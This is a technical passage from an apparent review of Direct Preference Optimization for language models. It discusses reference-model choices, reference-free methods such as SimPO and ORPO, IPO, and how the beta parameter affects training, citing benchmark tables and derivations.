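Rafailov and colleagues recommend using the SFT model as the reference when it wrote the responses in the preference pairs. When another model wrote them, they recommend first fine-tuning a model on the preferred responses, as they did for dialogue. The fine-tuned model then serves as both the reference and the starting policy. This fine-tuning reduces the mismatch between the reference model and whatever model produced the data.

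Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the preferred responses makes the reference model assign higher probability to the kind of text in the pairs, but hardly improves its ability to rank the two responses in a pair. Chen, Malladi and colleagues fine-tuned several models this way and found no significant rise in ranking accuracy. They were not surprised, because SFT gives a model no information about which of two responses is worse. Two answers to the same prompt are similar, so training on one tends to raise the probability of both.

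The policy also has to start from the tuned copy. Suppose tuning raises the log-probability of the preferred response by 40 nats and that of the rejected one by 25. If a developer tuned only the reference model, this pair would start with a margin of −15 nats and a weight of 0.82.

### A stronger model as the reference

An SFT reference keeps the policy close to the model that the developer is trying to improve. Liu and colleagues therefore tried two better models as references instead, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The table shows the best length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score over several values of beta.

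| Policy | Before DPO | Itself as reference | Mistral v0.2 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B (SFT) | 7.6 | 16.3 | 20.3 | 15.4 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 8.5 | 10.5 | 7.9 | 11.2 |

Each policy did best with a reference from its own family, and Tülu 2 got worse with the Mistral reference. Liu and colleagues conclude that a stronger reference helps only if it is similar enough to the policy. This is plausible, but it is based on four combinations of policy and reference, and Tülu 2 gained only 0.7 points from the Llama 3 reference. The policy and reference evidently do not need the same token vocabulary. Llama 3 and Tülu 2 can be combined even though they split text differently, because the loss uses only the log-probability of each whole response.

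The best beta with a suitable reference was 1.0, compared with 0.01 or 0.02 when the SFT model was its own reference. The weights on the pairs may explain this. At a beta of 1, a pair has a weight of almost 1 if the policy's lead is 20 nats below the reference model's, and about two billionths if it is 20 nats above. Training raises the policy's lead on each pair until it roughly matches the reference model's, then stops. In effect, the policy learns to imitate the stronger model's preferences on the pairs where that model has the larger lead. The Mistral policy's final score of 20.3 was close to the reference model's 20.6, which fits this account. Llama 3 70B scored 34.4, but using it as the reference transferred much less of its ability to the policy.

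Developers can use more than one reference model. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) describes a loss that averages the DPO losses for several reference models, each with its own share, so one poorly matched reference can no longer completely remove a pair's influence on training. For example, if a pair has a margin of 20 against one reference and zero against another, and the shares are equal, its weight at a beta of 0.1 is the average of 0.12 and 0.50, or 0.31.

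### Updating the reference during training

*Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2024) presents TR-DPO, which updates the reference model during training. The hard update replaces the reference model with the current policy every $\tau$ steps. The soft update moves the reference model's parameters a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the policy's after every step.

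A hard update resets every margin to zero and every weight to 0.50. If training updated the reference after each gain of 10 nats, the pair with a 30-nat deficit would close that deficit in three stages. At a beta of 0.1, its weight would never fall below 0.27, whereas under ordinary DPO it falls to 0.05.

Gorbatovski and colleagues' own motivation for TR-DPO is likelihood displacement. The loss surface flattens as margins grow, because the factor that controls its main curvature term, $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, falls from 0.25 at a margin of zero to 0.045 at a margin of 30. They suspect that once the probabilities of both responses have started to fall, this flatness makes the decline hard to reverse, and that updating the reference model restores the curvature. In a toy problem, ordinary DPO moved probability to responses outside the data, and TR-DPO moved it back towards the preferred ones.

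Gorbatovski and colleagues found large benchmark gains from updating the reference model during training in one setting. An SFT version of Llama 3 8B scored 18.2 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 after standard DPO, 27.3 with soft updates and 27.7 with hard updates. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the scores were 40.3, 43.5 and 42.8. The DPO scores come from Meng and colleagues' paper, and for the Instruct model the training data also differed. Gorbatovski and colleagues picked the best and worst of eight sampled responses, while Meng and colleagues used five, which may account for part of the Instruct model's smaller gain.

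Results on older models were mixed. In GPT-4's comparisons of Pythia models on dialogue and summaries, hard updates beat ordinary DPO in five of six cases, but soft updates won three and lost three. As described in the section on length, Lu and colleagues found that updating the reference made Tulu 2 wordier and lowered its length-controlled win rate.

In theory, updating the reference is much like lowering beta. If each stage ran to its optimum, three stages at a beta of 0.1 would end at the same policy as one run at a beta of 0.033, because the optimal margins add up. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested whether lowering beta was enough by training Pythia 2.8B at several values of beta. At the same large KL divergence from the SFT model, GPT-4 rated TR-DPO's answers higher than ordinary DPO's for qualities such as coherence and helpfulness, and ordinary DPO began to deteriorate earlier. The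 result therefore seems to depend on the path training takes as well as on the optimum.

A drawback of frequent updates is that they keep the weights of all pairs nearly equal. With $\alpha$ at 0.6, one of their better settings, the reference is never more than about a step behind the policy, so all margins stay near zero. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive loss without weights could make a model degenerate. The good results suggest that nearly equal weights can work in a limited run, but they don't show that the same is true of a long one.

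### A guiding reference trained beforehand

Pan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-DPO*, also use a trained policy as the reference. They first train the SFT model on the preference pairs with DPO or SimPO. The resulting model, which they call a guiding reference, then serves as the reference model in a second run, which starts again from the original SFT model and uses the same pairs.

The second run starts with unequal weights on the preference pairs, by design. Suppose the first run raised the preferred response's lead by 20 nats on one pair and lowered it by 10 nats on another. The second run then starts with margins of −20 and 10 nats on these pairs, which at a beta of 0.1 give weights of 0.88 and 0.27. Ordinary DPO gives more weight to whatever the policy has not yet learned, including wrong labels, whereas a guiding reference gives more weight to pairs that the first run was able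 to learn. It may therefore reduce the influence of some wrong labels, unless the first run memorised them.

Pan, Shen and colleagues tuned beta and the learning rate for every method. These are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Starting model | DPO | Pre-DPO, guide from DPO | SimPO | Pre-DPO, guide from SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B (SFT) | 10.5 | 12.5 | 13.1 | 18.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 36.3 | 39.3 | 33.8 | 35.0 |
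| Qwen 2.5 7B (SFT) | 24.8 | 27.4 | 34.7 | 37.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | 52.2 | 53.3 | 51.7 | 54.6 |

The second run improved the score in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 points on average. Extra computation does not explain the gain, at least for the Llama models, where two passes of ordinary DPO scored 11.0 and 35.2, below Pre-DPO's 12.5 and 39.3.

It is harder to say whether the guide works by picking out suitable pairs. To find out, Pan, Shen and colleagues split UltraFeedback into halves and trained a guide on each. On the first half, ordinary DPO scored 11.6, compared with 12.9 using a guide trained on the other half and 13.9 using a guide trained on the same half. On the second half, the three scores barely differed, at 13.9, 13.8 and 14.1. Liu and colleagues had tried nearly the same procedure on their Mistral model in 2024, with a reference that scored 16.2. The second run scored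 16.8 at the best of five betas and fell below the reference at the other four.

In both papers, the guided runs needed a larger beta than ordinary DPO. Ordinary DPO worked best with a beta of 0.005 on two of the four models. At that value, a margin of −20 gives a weight of 0.52, so a guide would barely change the weights.

### Overruling the reference where it is wrong

A better reference model still ranks many pairs in the wrong order. In *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization*, Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that three versions of Llama 3 8B gave to the chosen and rejected responses in UltraFeedback. Even the version trained with SimPO, whose loss is computed directly from the policy's own probabilities, favoured the rejected response in about 45% of pairs.

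They call the consequence premature satisfaction. With a beta of 1, a reference lead of −3 and a policy lead of −1, the margin is 2 and the weight is only 0.12, although the policy still prefers the wrong response. They replace $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ with $\max(0, \Delta_{\text{ref}})$, so that the reference model affects the margin only when it agrees with the label. They call the method HyPO, a name Song and colleagues had already given to an unrelated KL penalty. The pair with a 30-nat deficit would then start with a weight of 0.95 at a beta of 0.1 and fall to 0.50 when the policy became neutral. Yuan and colleagues report an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO on chat benchmarks.

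Clipping treats every disagreement between the reference model and the label as the model's error. Some of these labels are probably wrong, and clipping increases their effect on training. It also brings back a length problem when log-probabilities are summed over tokens. The reference model can assign a long preferred response a log-probability hundreds of nats lower than that of a short rejected one. Ordinary DPO subtracts this difference, whereas the clipped loss trains the policy to overcome it.

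### The case for having no reference

Reference-free methods remove the reference term for every pair. Meng and colleagues give two reasons for doing so in SimPO, the first of which is to save memory and compute. *A Comprehensive Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) estimates that using a reference model doubles the memory and the number of forward passes. This argument is weaker when the reference is fixed, because its log-probabilities never change. A developer can compute them once, store two numbers per pair and unload the model.

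The second reason is that users receive text from the policy alone. After DPO, the policy gave the preferred response the higher average log-probability in only about half of Meng and colleagues' training pairs. A loss without a reference model directly trains the policy's ranking, and a misranked pair keeps a large weight until the policy ranks it correctly.

*ORPO* (2024) goes further and merges SFT with preference training, so there is no earlier SFT model to serve as a reference. Its loss adds a preference term to the SFT loss:

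$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}} = -\log p_w - \lambda \log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p_w/(1-p_w)}{p_l/(1-p_l)}\right)$$

Here $p_w$ and $p_l$ are the geometric means of the token probabilities in the chosen and rejected responses. The loss compares odds because a ratio of probabilities would suppress rejected responses too strongly in a model that has not yet adapted to the task. If $p_w$ is 0.5, $p_l$ must fall to 0.18 for the value inside the sigmoid to reach 1 with a ratio of probabilities, but only to 0.27 with a ratio of odds.

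SimPO has no SFT term. Meng and colleagues say that a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of language models keep the policy close to its starting point. On an SFT version of Mistral 7B, SimPO scored 21.5 on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, compared with 15.1 for DPO and 14.7 for ORPO. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, SimPO scored 32.1 and DPO scored 26.8.

### What the reference was doing

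Liu and colleagues answered with a more controlled comparison. They removed the reference model from the DPO loss, changed nothing else, and tuned beta separately for both versions. On their Mistral model, DPO scored 16.3 and the reference-free loss 12.8. The reference-free policy's answers averaged 744 tokens, compared with 359 for DPO and 205 before training. The reference-free policy also ranked more pairs correctly than DPO (69.7% against 60.5%), which is further evidence that good ranking does not guarantee good answers. Tuning beta also put DPO ahead of ORPO, which had scored 14.7 in a comparable setting. ORPO had looked better only when compared with a DPO model trained at a beta of 0.1.

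This comparison shows that a method without a reference model needs something else in its place. It does not refute SimPO. Deleting the reference from a loss that sums over tokens creates a length problem, which SimPO avoids by averaging, and SimPO's 21.5 came from a very similar Mistral model and the same preference dataset.

SimPO's advantage may also come more from averaging than from leaving out the reference model. In Pan, Shen and colleagues' results, SimPO clearly beat DPO on the two SFT models but was slightly behind on the two Instruct models. The Instruct models trained on their own responses, which differed less in length, and Pan, Shen and colleagues suggest that this left averaging with less to correct. If leaving out the reference model were the main benefit, it should have helped in both settings.

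The theory gives a reason for caution. Liu and colleagues proved that the reference-free loss corresponds to maximising reward plus $\beta$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads its probability. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Without a reference model, the formula for the optimal policy contains no information about what text normally looks like. Nearly all of the roughly $10^{470}$ possible 100-token responses are nonsense. At a beta of 0.1, one good response would need a reward 108 units higher than the nonsense responses just to match their combined probability. No preference data could support such a gap. A reference-free run still produces sensible text because it starts from a sensible model and stops long before it reaches the optimum.

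In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, Çağatan and Akgün (2025) extended the equivalence to SimPO, treating its averaging and target margin as practical additions. They then tested the entropy objective in online reinforcement learning, where the policy generates new responses during training and a reward model scores them. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts.

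At a learning rate where training with a KL penalty worked well, the version with an entropy bonus over-optimised at all three model sizes, meaning that it exploited flaws in the reward model while real quality fell. Much lower learning rates stabilised the smallest and largest models. For the smallest, training worked just as well without the bonus, so the bonus did not explain the stability. The 2.8B model never beat its SFT starting point at any setting tested.

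Çağatan and Akgün attribute the failure to how the two terms respond when the policy drifts from the reference model. The KL penalty grows and pulls the policy back, whereas an entropy bonus pushes it further away by rewarding text to which it gives a low probability. Reversing the sign of the bonus prevented over-optimisation in the 1B model but not in the 2.8B model, so the bonus is probably only part of the cause. Each setting had a single run, and all the results come from one task.

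The failures occurred in online training, whereas SimPO normally trains on a fixed set of pairs. Çağatan and Akgün think that the fixed data and SimPO's target margin partly replace the reference model. When they trained Pythia 1B with DPO, the reference model's average lead per batch stayed within a narrow range, much like a constant target. But a batch average hides the variation between pairs, and a constant is a poor substitute for the reference model on a pair with a 30-nat deficit. They conclude that a reference model is neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent over-optimisation on fixed data, where the learning rate, margin and model size also matter. A developer who plans to keep generating new responses has a stronger reason to keep a reference model.

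## What the beta parameter controls

With unlimited training, beta would control how closely DPO ties the policy to the reference model, which is the role descriptions of DPO usually give it. A large beta would keep the policy close, and a small one would let it move away. In a real run, beta also changes the size of the updates, so a very small beta can leave the policy almost where it started.

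### Three roles for one number

In the derivation, beta weights the KL divergence in the RLHF objective and sets the exponent 1/beta in the optimal policy. Both roles suggest that a smaller beta moves the policy further from the reference model. When labels split 73 to 27, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the optimal margin from about 10 nats to about 100.

Third, beta multiplies the gradient. The loss pushes up each pair's margin with a strength of beta times the pair's weight, $\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$. Every margin starts at zero, so the initial push is β/2, or 0.05 at a beta of 0.1 and 0.005 at 0.01. With plain gradient descent at the same learning rate, lowering beta from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first steps a tenth as long and puts the optimum ten times as far away, so the policy needs roughly 100 times as many steps to reach it.

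Kruzhilov (2026) points out in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* that even the statistical meaning of beta combines two quantities. Suppose the RLHF objective penalises each nat of KL divergence from the reference model by $\lambda$, and annotators' judgements contain noise of scale $s$, so that they prefer one response to another with probability $\sigma(\Delta r/s)$, where $\Delta r$ is the reward difference. The same derivation then gives $\beta = \lambda/s$. A strict penalty with noisy annotators can therefore produce the same beta as a mild penalty with reliable ones, and we cannot distinguish the two cases from preference pairs alone.

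### A sweep on two chat models

Liu and colleagues trained their Mistral and Tülu 2 models on UltraFeedback for three passes at five values of beta, choosing each run's checkpoint by its validation loss. These are the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores:

| Beta | Mistral 7B | Tülu 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 7.6 | 8.5 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 9.4 |
| 0.05 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| 0.02 | 16.1 | 10.5 |
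| 0.01 | 16.3 | 7.9 |
| 0.005 | 12.4 | Degenerate output |

The best beta was 0.01 for Mistral and 0.02 for Tülu 2, well below the 0.1 used to train Zephyr and Tülu 2 from the same starting models. Mistral's scores at 0.01 and 0.02 are too close to separate. The drop in score below the best beta is much clearer, and for Tülu 2 it is abrupt. Halving beta from 0.02 to 0.01 took Tülu 2's score below its starting point, and halving it again made the model unusable.

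The policies trained with a beta of 0.005 ranked held-out pairs most accurately, but they had moved too far from the reference model. Liu and colleagues compared the probabilities of individual tokens before and after training, and found that as beta fell, a larger share of tokens had probabilities very different from the reference model's. They suspect that these extreme changes made the models unstable.

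### Where training stops

Kruzhilov found the opposite failure, in which training with a small beta barely changed the policy. He trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on HelpSteer3 with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), where each step is the batch gradient times the learning rate. He used the same learning rate for every beta.

His explanation uses a tolerance, $\tau$. Once the push on a pair falls below $\tau$, noise in the updates, the decaying learning rate and the limited number of steps keep the margin from growing much further. Setting the push equal to the tolerance and solving for the margin gives the point where training stops:

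$$\beta\,\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin}) = \tau \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{margin}^* = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{\beta}{\tau} - 1\right), \qquad \beta > 2\tau$$

If beta is at most $2\tau$, a range Kruzhilov calls the dead zone, the initial push of $\beta/2$ is already within the tolerance $\tau$. Just above this range, a larger beta gives a stronger push, so the margin grows further before the push fades. Beyond about $4.6\tau$, the sigmoid reduces the push so quickly as the margin grows that a larger beta stops training at a smaller margin.

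He estimated a tolerance of about 0.0006 for these runs. With that tolerance, the dead zone ends at a beta of 0.0012. The final margin peaks at about 464 nats near a beta of 0.00275 and falls to 51 nats by a beta of 0.1. The table compares the formula with the measured margins on held-out pairs and with the KL divergence from the reference model.

| Beta | Predicted margin | Measured mean margin | KL divergence per token |
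|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0 | 16 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0 | 28 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 424 | 122 | 0.83 |
| 0.0025 | 461 | 152 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 275 | 75 | 0.54 |
| 0.02 | 174 | 45 | 0.29 |
| 0.075 | 64 | 22 | 0.07 |
| 0.3 | 21 | 12 | 0.01 |

The measured margins rise and fall as predicted, but for betas from 0.002 to 0.075 the predicted margins are three to four times too large. Kruzhilov attributes this to the prediction being a ceiling for a single pair, while the measurement is an average over 1,920 pairs, most of which stay far below that ceiling. The position of the peak doesn't test the theory, because he used it to estimate the tolerance. The slope to the right of the peak is better evidence, because one tolerance fits a range of betas.

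The dead zone is less dead than its name. At a beta of 0.001 the formula predicts no movement, yet the policy ended further from the reference model than it did at 0.02. Slow training explains these runs better than halted training does. The learning rates of all the steps add up to about 0.91, and the average gradient of the margin had a length of about 250 at the start. If the push stayed at β/2 and that gradient kept its length, the mean margin would grow by

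$$0.91 \times 250^2 \times \frac{\beta}{2}$$

This is 14 nats at a beta of 0.0005 and 28 nats at 0.001, compared with measured values of 16 and 28. The close match is partly luck, because the gradient lengthened in other runs. Still, it suggests that a higher learning rate or more steps would have moved these policies further. Kruzhilov treats the tolerance as a summary of one training setup, not as a constant of DPO.

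### Equal losses, different policies

The DPO loss depends only on the product of beta and the margin. A margin of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 and a margin of 50 nats at a beta of 0.02 both give a loss of 0.313, although the first policy has moved twice as far on that pair. Similar margins can also give very different losses. In the runs above, the mean margin was 28 nats at a beta of 0.001 and 22 nats at 0.075. A pair at the mean margin has a loss of 0.679 in the first run, slightly below the starting value of 0.693, and 0.177 in the second.

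Kruzhilov tested how misleading this can be by training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on UltraFeedback at two betas, choosing learning rates that kept beta times the learning rate the same. The figures are averages over four runs, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct judged the AlpacaEval answers.

| Beta | Learning rate | Validation loss | KL divergence per token | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.521 | 0.81 | 48.6 |
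| 0.02 | 0.0005 | 0.522 | 0.28 | 62.4 |

The two runs differed by 14 points on the benchmark, yet a developer choosing by validation loss would have had no reason to prefer either. Validation losses often coincide like this, but not always. In a similar comparison on Anthropic's dialogues, the two losses differed by up to 0.03.

His remedy is to divide the loss by beta and subtract a constant, which gives the centred-softplus loss:

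$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{centred}} = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1 + e^{-\beta \times \text{margin}}}{2}\right)$$

For any positive beta, the same policy minimises the rescaled loss and the DPO loss, but the rescaled loss has a derivative of $-\sigma(-\beta \times \text{margin})$ with respect to the margin, without beta in front. The margin is zero at the start of training, so the derivative starts at −1/2 whatever the beta. In the stopping model, the final margin then falls steadily as beta rises, with no dead zone or peak. The loss also distinguishes policies that have moved by different amounts, giving −38 for a margin of 100 nats at a beta of 0.01 and −19 for a margin of 50 nats at 0.02. As beta approaches zero, the loss approaches minus half the margin, which keeps falling as the margin grows, and Kruzhilov found training at that limit less stable.

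The centred loss lets a developer change beta without also changing the step size, but it does not by itself train better models. Under SGD, dividing the loss by beta has the same effect on the updates as dividing the learning rate by beta. In eight paired runs with matched learning rates, models trained with the centred loss scored 55.5 on AlpacaEval 2 and those trained with ordinary DPO scored 54.7. The difference was not statistically significant.

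### From plain gradient descent to AdamW

Developers usually train language models with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradient. Let $h$ be a gradient with the factor beta taken out, and let $m$ and $v$ be AdamW's running averages of $h$ and $h^2$. The main part of the update is then

$$-\text{learning rate} \times \frac{\beta m}{\beta\sqrt{v} + \epsilon}$$

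where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant, $10^{-8}$ by default, that prevents division by zero. Beta cancels unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ matters. Kruzhilov estimated the point at which $\epsilon$ halves the update at the start of training. It was a beta of about $10^{-5}$ for one model and $7 \times 10^{-7}$ for another, and it fell further as the gradients grew. At the betas of 0.01 to 0.2 that developers normally use, the effect is negligible.

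His AdamW runs on UltraFeedback agree. Qwen3-4B-Instruct stayed near the reference model at betas of $10^{-6}$ and below, but learned clearly at 0.001, which is inside the dead zone of the SGD sweep. The dead zone and the peak at 0.0025 therefore do not carry over to an ordinary AdamW run. With AdamW, lowering beta mostly does what the KL interpretation predicts, and the danger is that the policy moves too far from the reference model, as in Liu and colleagues' sweep. Losses at different betas are not comparable with either optimiser, because the loss formula includes beta.

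All of Kruzhilov's runs used models of at most 3 to 4 billion parameters and trained small added matrices instead of the full network. Nobody has yet shown where the boundaries are for larger models.

### When every label is certain

Beta can also fail to constrain the optimal policy. If everyone prefers the same response, the Bradley–Terry model requires an infinite difference in reward. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, observe that the optimal policy then gives the losing response zero probability whatever the value of beta. Regularisation weakens as agreement in the labels increases.

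Real preferences are rarely unanimous, but small samples of them often are. If 80% of people prefer the first response, five independent labels will all favour it 33% of the time. A pair with only one label is always unanimous, so beta sets no limit on its margin. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues suggest that RLHF suffers less because its separate reward model never fits such labels perfectly, so the rewards stay finite. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this accidental protection.

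"A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences" traces the weakening of the KL penalty to the objective used in RLHF and DPO. Both methods in effect maximise the log-odds of winning a comparison. Raising a response's chance of winning from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3 to the log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% adds only 0.4. The paper's alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the probability of winning, minus the usual KL penalty. Under IPO, the first improvement adds 0.009 and the second adds 0.1. Because a probability cannot exceed one, the KL penalty always keeps some influence.

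The corresponding loss on a preference pair is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\text{margin} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

Training pulls each margin towards a fixed target and back again if it overshoots. At a beta of 0.1 the target is 5 nats. When several labels on the same two responses disagree, the best margin is their average target, with the sign reversed for labels that favour the other response:

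| Labels favouring the first response | Optimal margin, DPO | Optimal margin, IPO |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 10 | 2.3 |
| 95% | 29 | 4.5 |
| 99.9% | 69 | 5.0 |
| 100% | No limit | 5.0 |

IPO also does not use the Bradley–Terry model, so it allows cyclic preferences. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) cites both advantages.

IPO's fixed target margin can be too small to correct the reference model's ranking. If the reference model puts the rejected response 30 nats ahead, a margin of 5 leaves it 25 nats ahead even when IPO's loss is zero. Chen, Malladi and colleagues show that the target must exceed the reference model's largest deficit for perfect training to rank every pair correctly. For a deficit of 30 nats, beta must be below 0.017. IPO also constrains only the difference between the two responses' log-ratios. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference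 Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) notes that each response can still drift far from its reference probability, so likelihood displacement remains possible.

Beta affects the step size in IPO in the opposite direction from DPO. The derivative of the IPO loss at a margin of zero is −1/β, so a smaller beta makes the first SGD steps larger. Reducing beta from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the magnitude of this derivative from 10 to 100. A learning rate or beta that worked for DPO is therefore a poor guide to what will work for IPO.

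### Over-optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to over-optimise, but *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar decline when quality is plotted against KL divergence. The researchers trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) at seven betas each. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

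For all three losses, the win rate first rose with the KL divergence and then fell. At the smaller betas, the 6.9B models were mostly at their best after a quarter of one pass over the data, and got worse as training continued. The 1B models drifted furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost at once. IPO reached lower KL divergences than DPO at the same beta and was less prone to the decline, showing little or none at 6.9B. This is the best evidence on language models for IPO's bounded objective, since Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues tested it only on small illustrative problems. The comparison at equal beta is loose, though, because the version of IPO in these experiments has a target of 1/β, twice that of the original.

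A formula that earlier researchers had fitted to RLHF also described the win rates. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and two fitted constants, $a$ and $b$, it is

$$\text{win rate} \approx d\,(a - b \log d)$$

The equation's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ fitted about as well as the equation. The results are therefore stronger evidence for a hump-shaped curve than for this particular equation.

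A large beta does not prevent a model from learning the wrong features. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues measured the share of variation in the implicit reward that response length alone could explain. The share was higher in small models and in runs that stayed closer to the reference model. They hypothesise that a policy with little room to change relies more on simple features such as length. Park and colleagues' length penalty changed the curve but did not remove the decline.

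Later work has tried to replace the KL penalty. Chi-squared preference optimisation, which Audrey Huang and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a penalty based on both the ratio of a response's new probability to its reference probability and the logarithm of that ratio. If a response becomes 1,000 times more likely, the ratio is 1,000 but its logarithm is only 6.9. In the loss, each log-ratio $\rho$ becomes $\rho + e^{\rho}$. Suppose beta is 0.1, the rejected response keeps its reference probability, and training stops when the value inside the sigmoid reaches 1. The preferred response would then be 22,000 times more likely than before under DPO, but only about 9 times more likely under the new loss. The new loss restrains large increases much more than large decreases, because $e^{\rho}$ is close to zero when $\rho$ is very negative.

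### Adapting beta to the data

The best beta also depends on the preference pairs. In *β-DPO*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024) compared Anthropic's dialogues, where the two responses are often similar, with a version in which a fine-tuned Pythia model wrote every rejected response. Raising beta from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered a 1.4B model's win rate from 42% to 33% on the original pairs, but a larger beta helped on the altered pairs. They attribute the difference to overfitting on pairs whose responses are easy to tell apart. The preferred and rejected responses in the altered pairs also come from different sources, so a larger beta may have helped by limiting how far the policy moved towards the style of the preferred responses.

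Their method, beta-DPO, adjusts beta for every batch. Let $M$ be a pair's margin times the base value $\beta_0$, let $\bar M$ be the average of $M$ over the batch, and let $M_0$ be a moving average over recent batches:

$$\beta_{\text{batch}} = \big[1 + \alpha(\bar M - M_0)\big]\,\beta_0$$

With $\beta_0$ at 0.1 and $\alpha$ at 0.5, a batch whose average $M$ is 0.4 above the recent average gets a beta of 0.12. The method also samples 80% of each batch for training, favouring pairs whose $M$ is close to the recent average. This tends to drop pairs that the policy already separates widely and pairs that it ranks opposite to their labels, some of which may be mislabelled.

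| Win rate on Anthropic's dialogues | Pythia 410M | Pythia 2.8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 26.2 | 51.5 |
| Adaptive beta only | 27.2 | 55.2 |
| Filtering only | 29.0 | 53.4 |
| Both | 30.2 | 57.1 |

On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, the full method raised the score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 40.4 to 43.4 and that of a Mistral model from 21.0 to 23.6. The size of the gains from adaptation alone is surprising because an average over a random batch of 64 pairs varies little. If $M$ had a standard deviation of 1 across pairs, the batch average would typically be within about 0.13 of the overall mean, so beta would stay between roughly 0.094 and 0.106.

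Setting beta separately for each pair worked worse than setting it for each batch. When 40% of the pairs came from the altered dataset, DPO won 29.2% of comparisons, batch-level adaptation 34.9% and pair-level adaptation 16.8%. Wu and colleagues found that pair-level adaptation widened the spread of margins and so made outliers more extreme. Unless the software sets a lower limit, the formula with $\alpha$ at 0.5 would also give a negative beta to any pair whose margin is more than 2 below the recent average, and that pair's update would favour the rejected response.

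The three roles of beta also mean that a larger beta does not always make updates more cautious. Under SGD, raising beta strengthens the update from a pair until beta times the margin reaches about 1.28, which is a margin of about 13 nats at a beta of 0.1. Above that, raising beta weakens the update.

Kruzhilov's survey of related losses includes two further adaptive methods. GAPO, from 2024, uses an estimate $\hat p$ of how likely people are to agree with the label, and multiplies beta by $2\hat p - 1$. A pair with 95% agreement keeps 90% of its beta and one with 60% agreement keeps 20%, so doubtful labels have less influence. Alpha-DPO, from 2025, starts from SimPO and leaves beta fixed. It adjusts each pair's target lead based on how the pair's margin against a reference model compares with other pairs' margins. Beta still multiplies the gradient in both methods, so neither separates its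 effect from that of the learning rate.

### What a sweep has to vary and measure

A sweep over beta at one learning rate can find a good beta for that learning rate, but isolating the effect of beta requires varying the learning rate too. With SGD, runs have the same initial step size if beta times the learning rate is held constant, whereas with AdamW at ordinary values of beta, they have the same initial step size if the learning rate itself is held constant. Length-normalised losses need a separate, larger range of beta values.

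Comparing only final checkpoints can make a good beta look bad, because a policy trained with a small beta may perform best early in the first pass through the data. Repeated runs are also necessary. In Kruzhilov's UltraFeedback comparison, the AlpacaEval score at a beta of 0.02 had a standard deviation of 1.3 points across four runs, which is several times the gap between Mistral's two best settings in Liu and colleagues' sweep.

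A developer cannot choose the best beta from the DPO loss or the implicit reward's accuracy. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues found no clear relationship between either measure and the win rate among models of the same size. Kruzhilov instead computes the loss with beta fixed at 1 for every run, which allows comparison across betas, but this loss mainly tracks the margin and was lowest where the policy had moved furthest from the reference model. A developer needs to sample new answers from each policy, measure the policy's KL divergence from the reference model and the answers' length, and score the answers with a length-controlled comparison and at least one test that does not depend on a judge's preferences, such as IFEval. Plotting those scores against the KL divergence shows whether a better beta improved what the policy learned or only stopped it at a better distance from the reference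 model.

The appropriate value of beta depends on the dataset as well as the model. When Wu and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, the effect of raising beta reversed.
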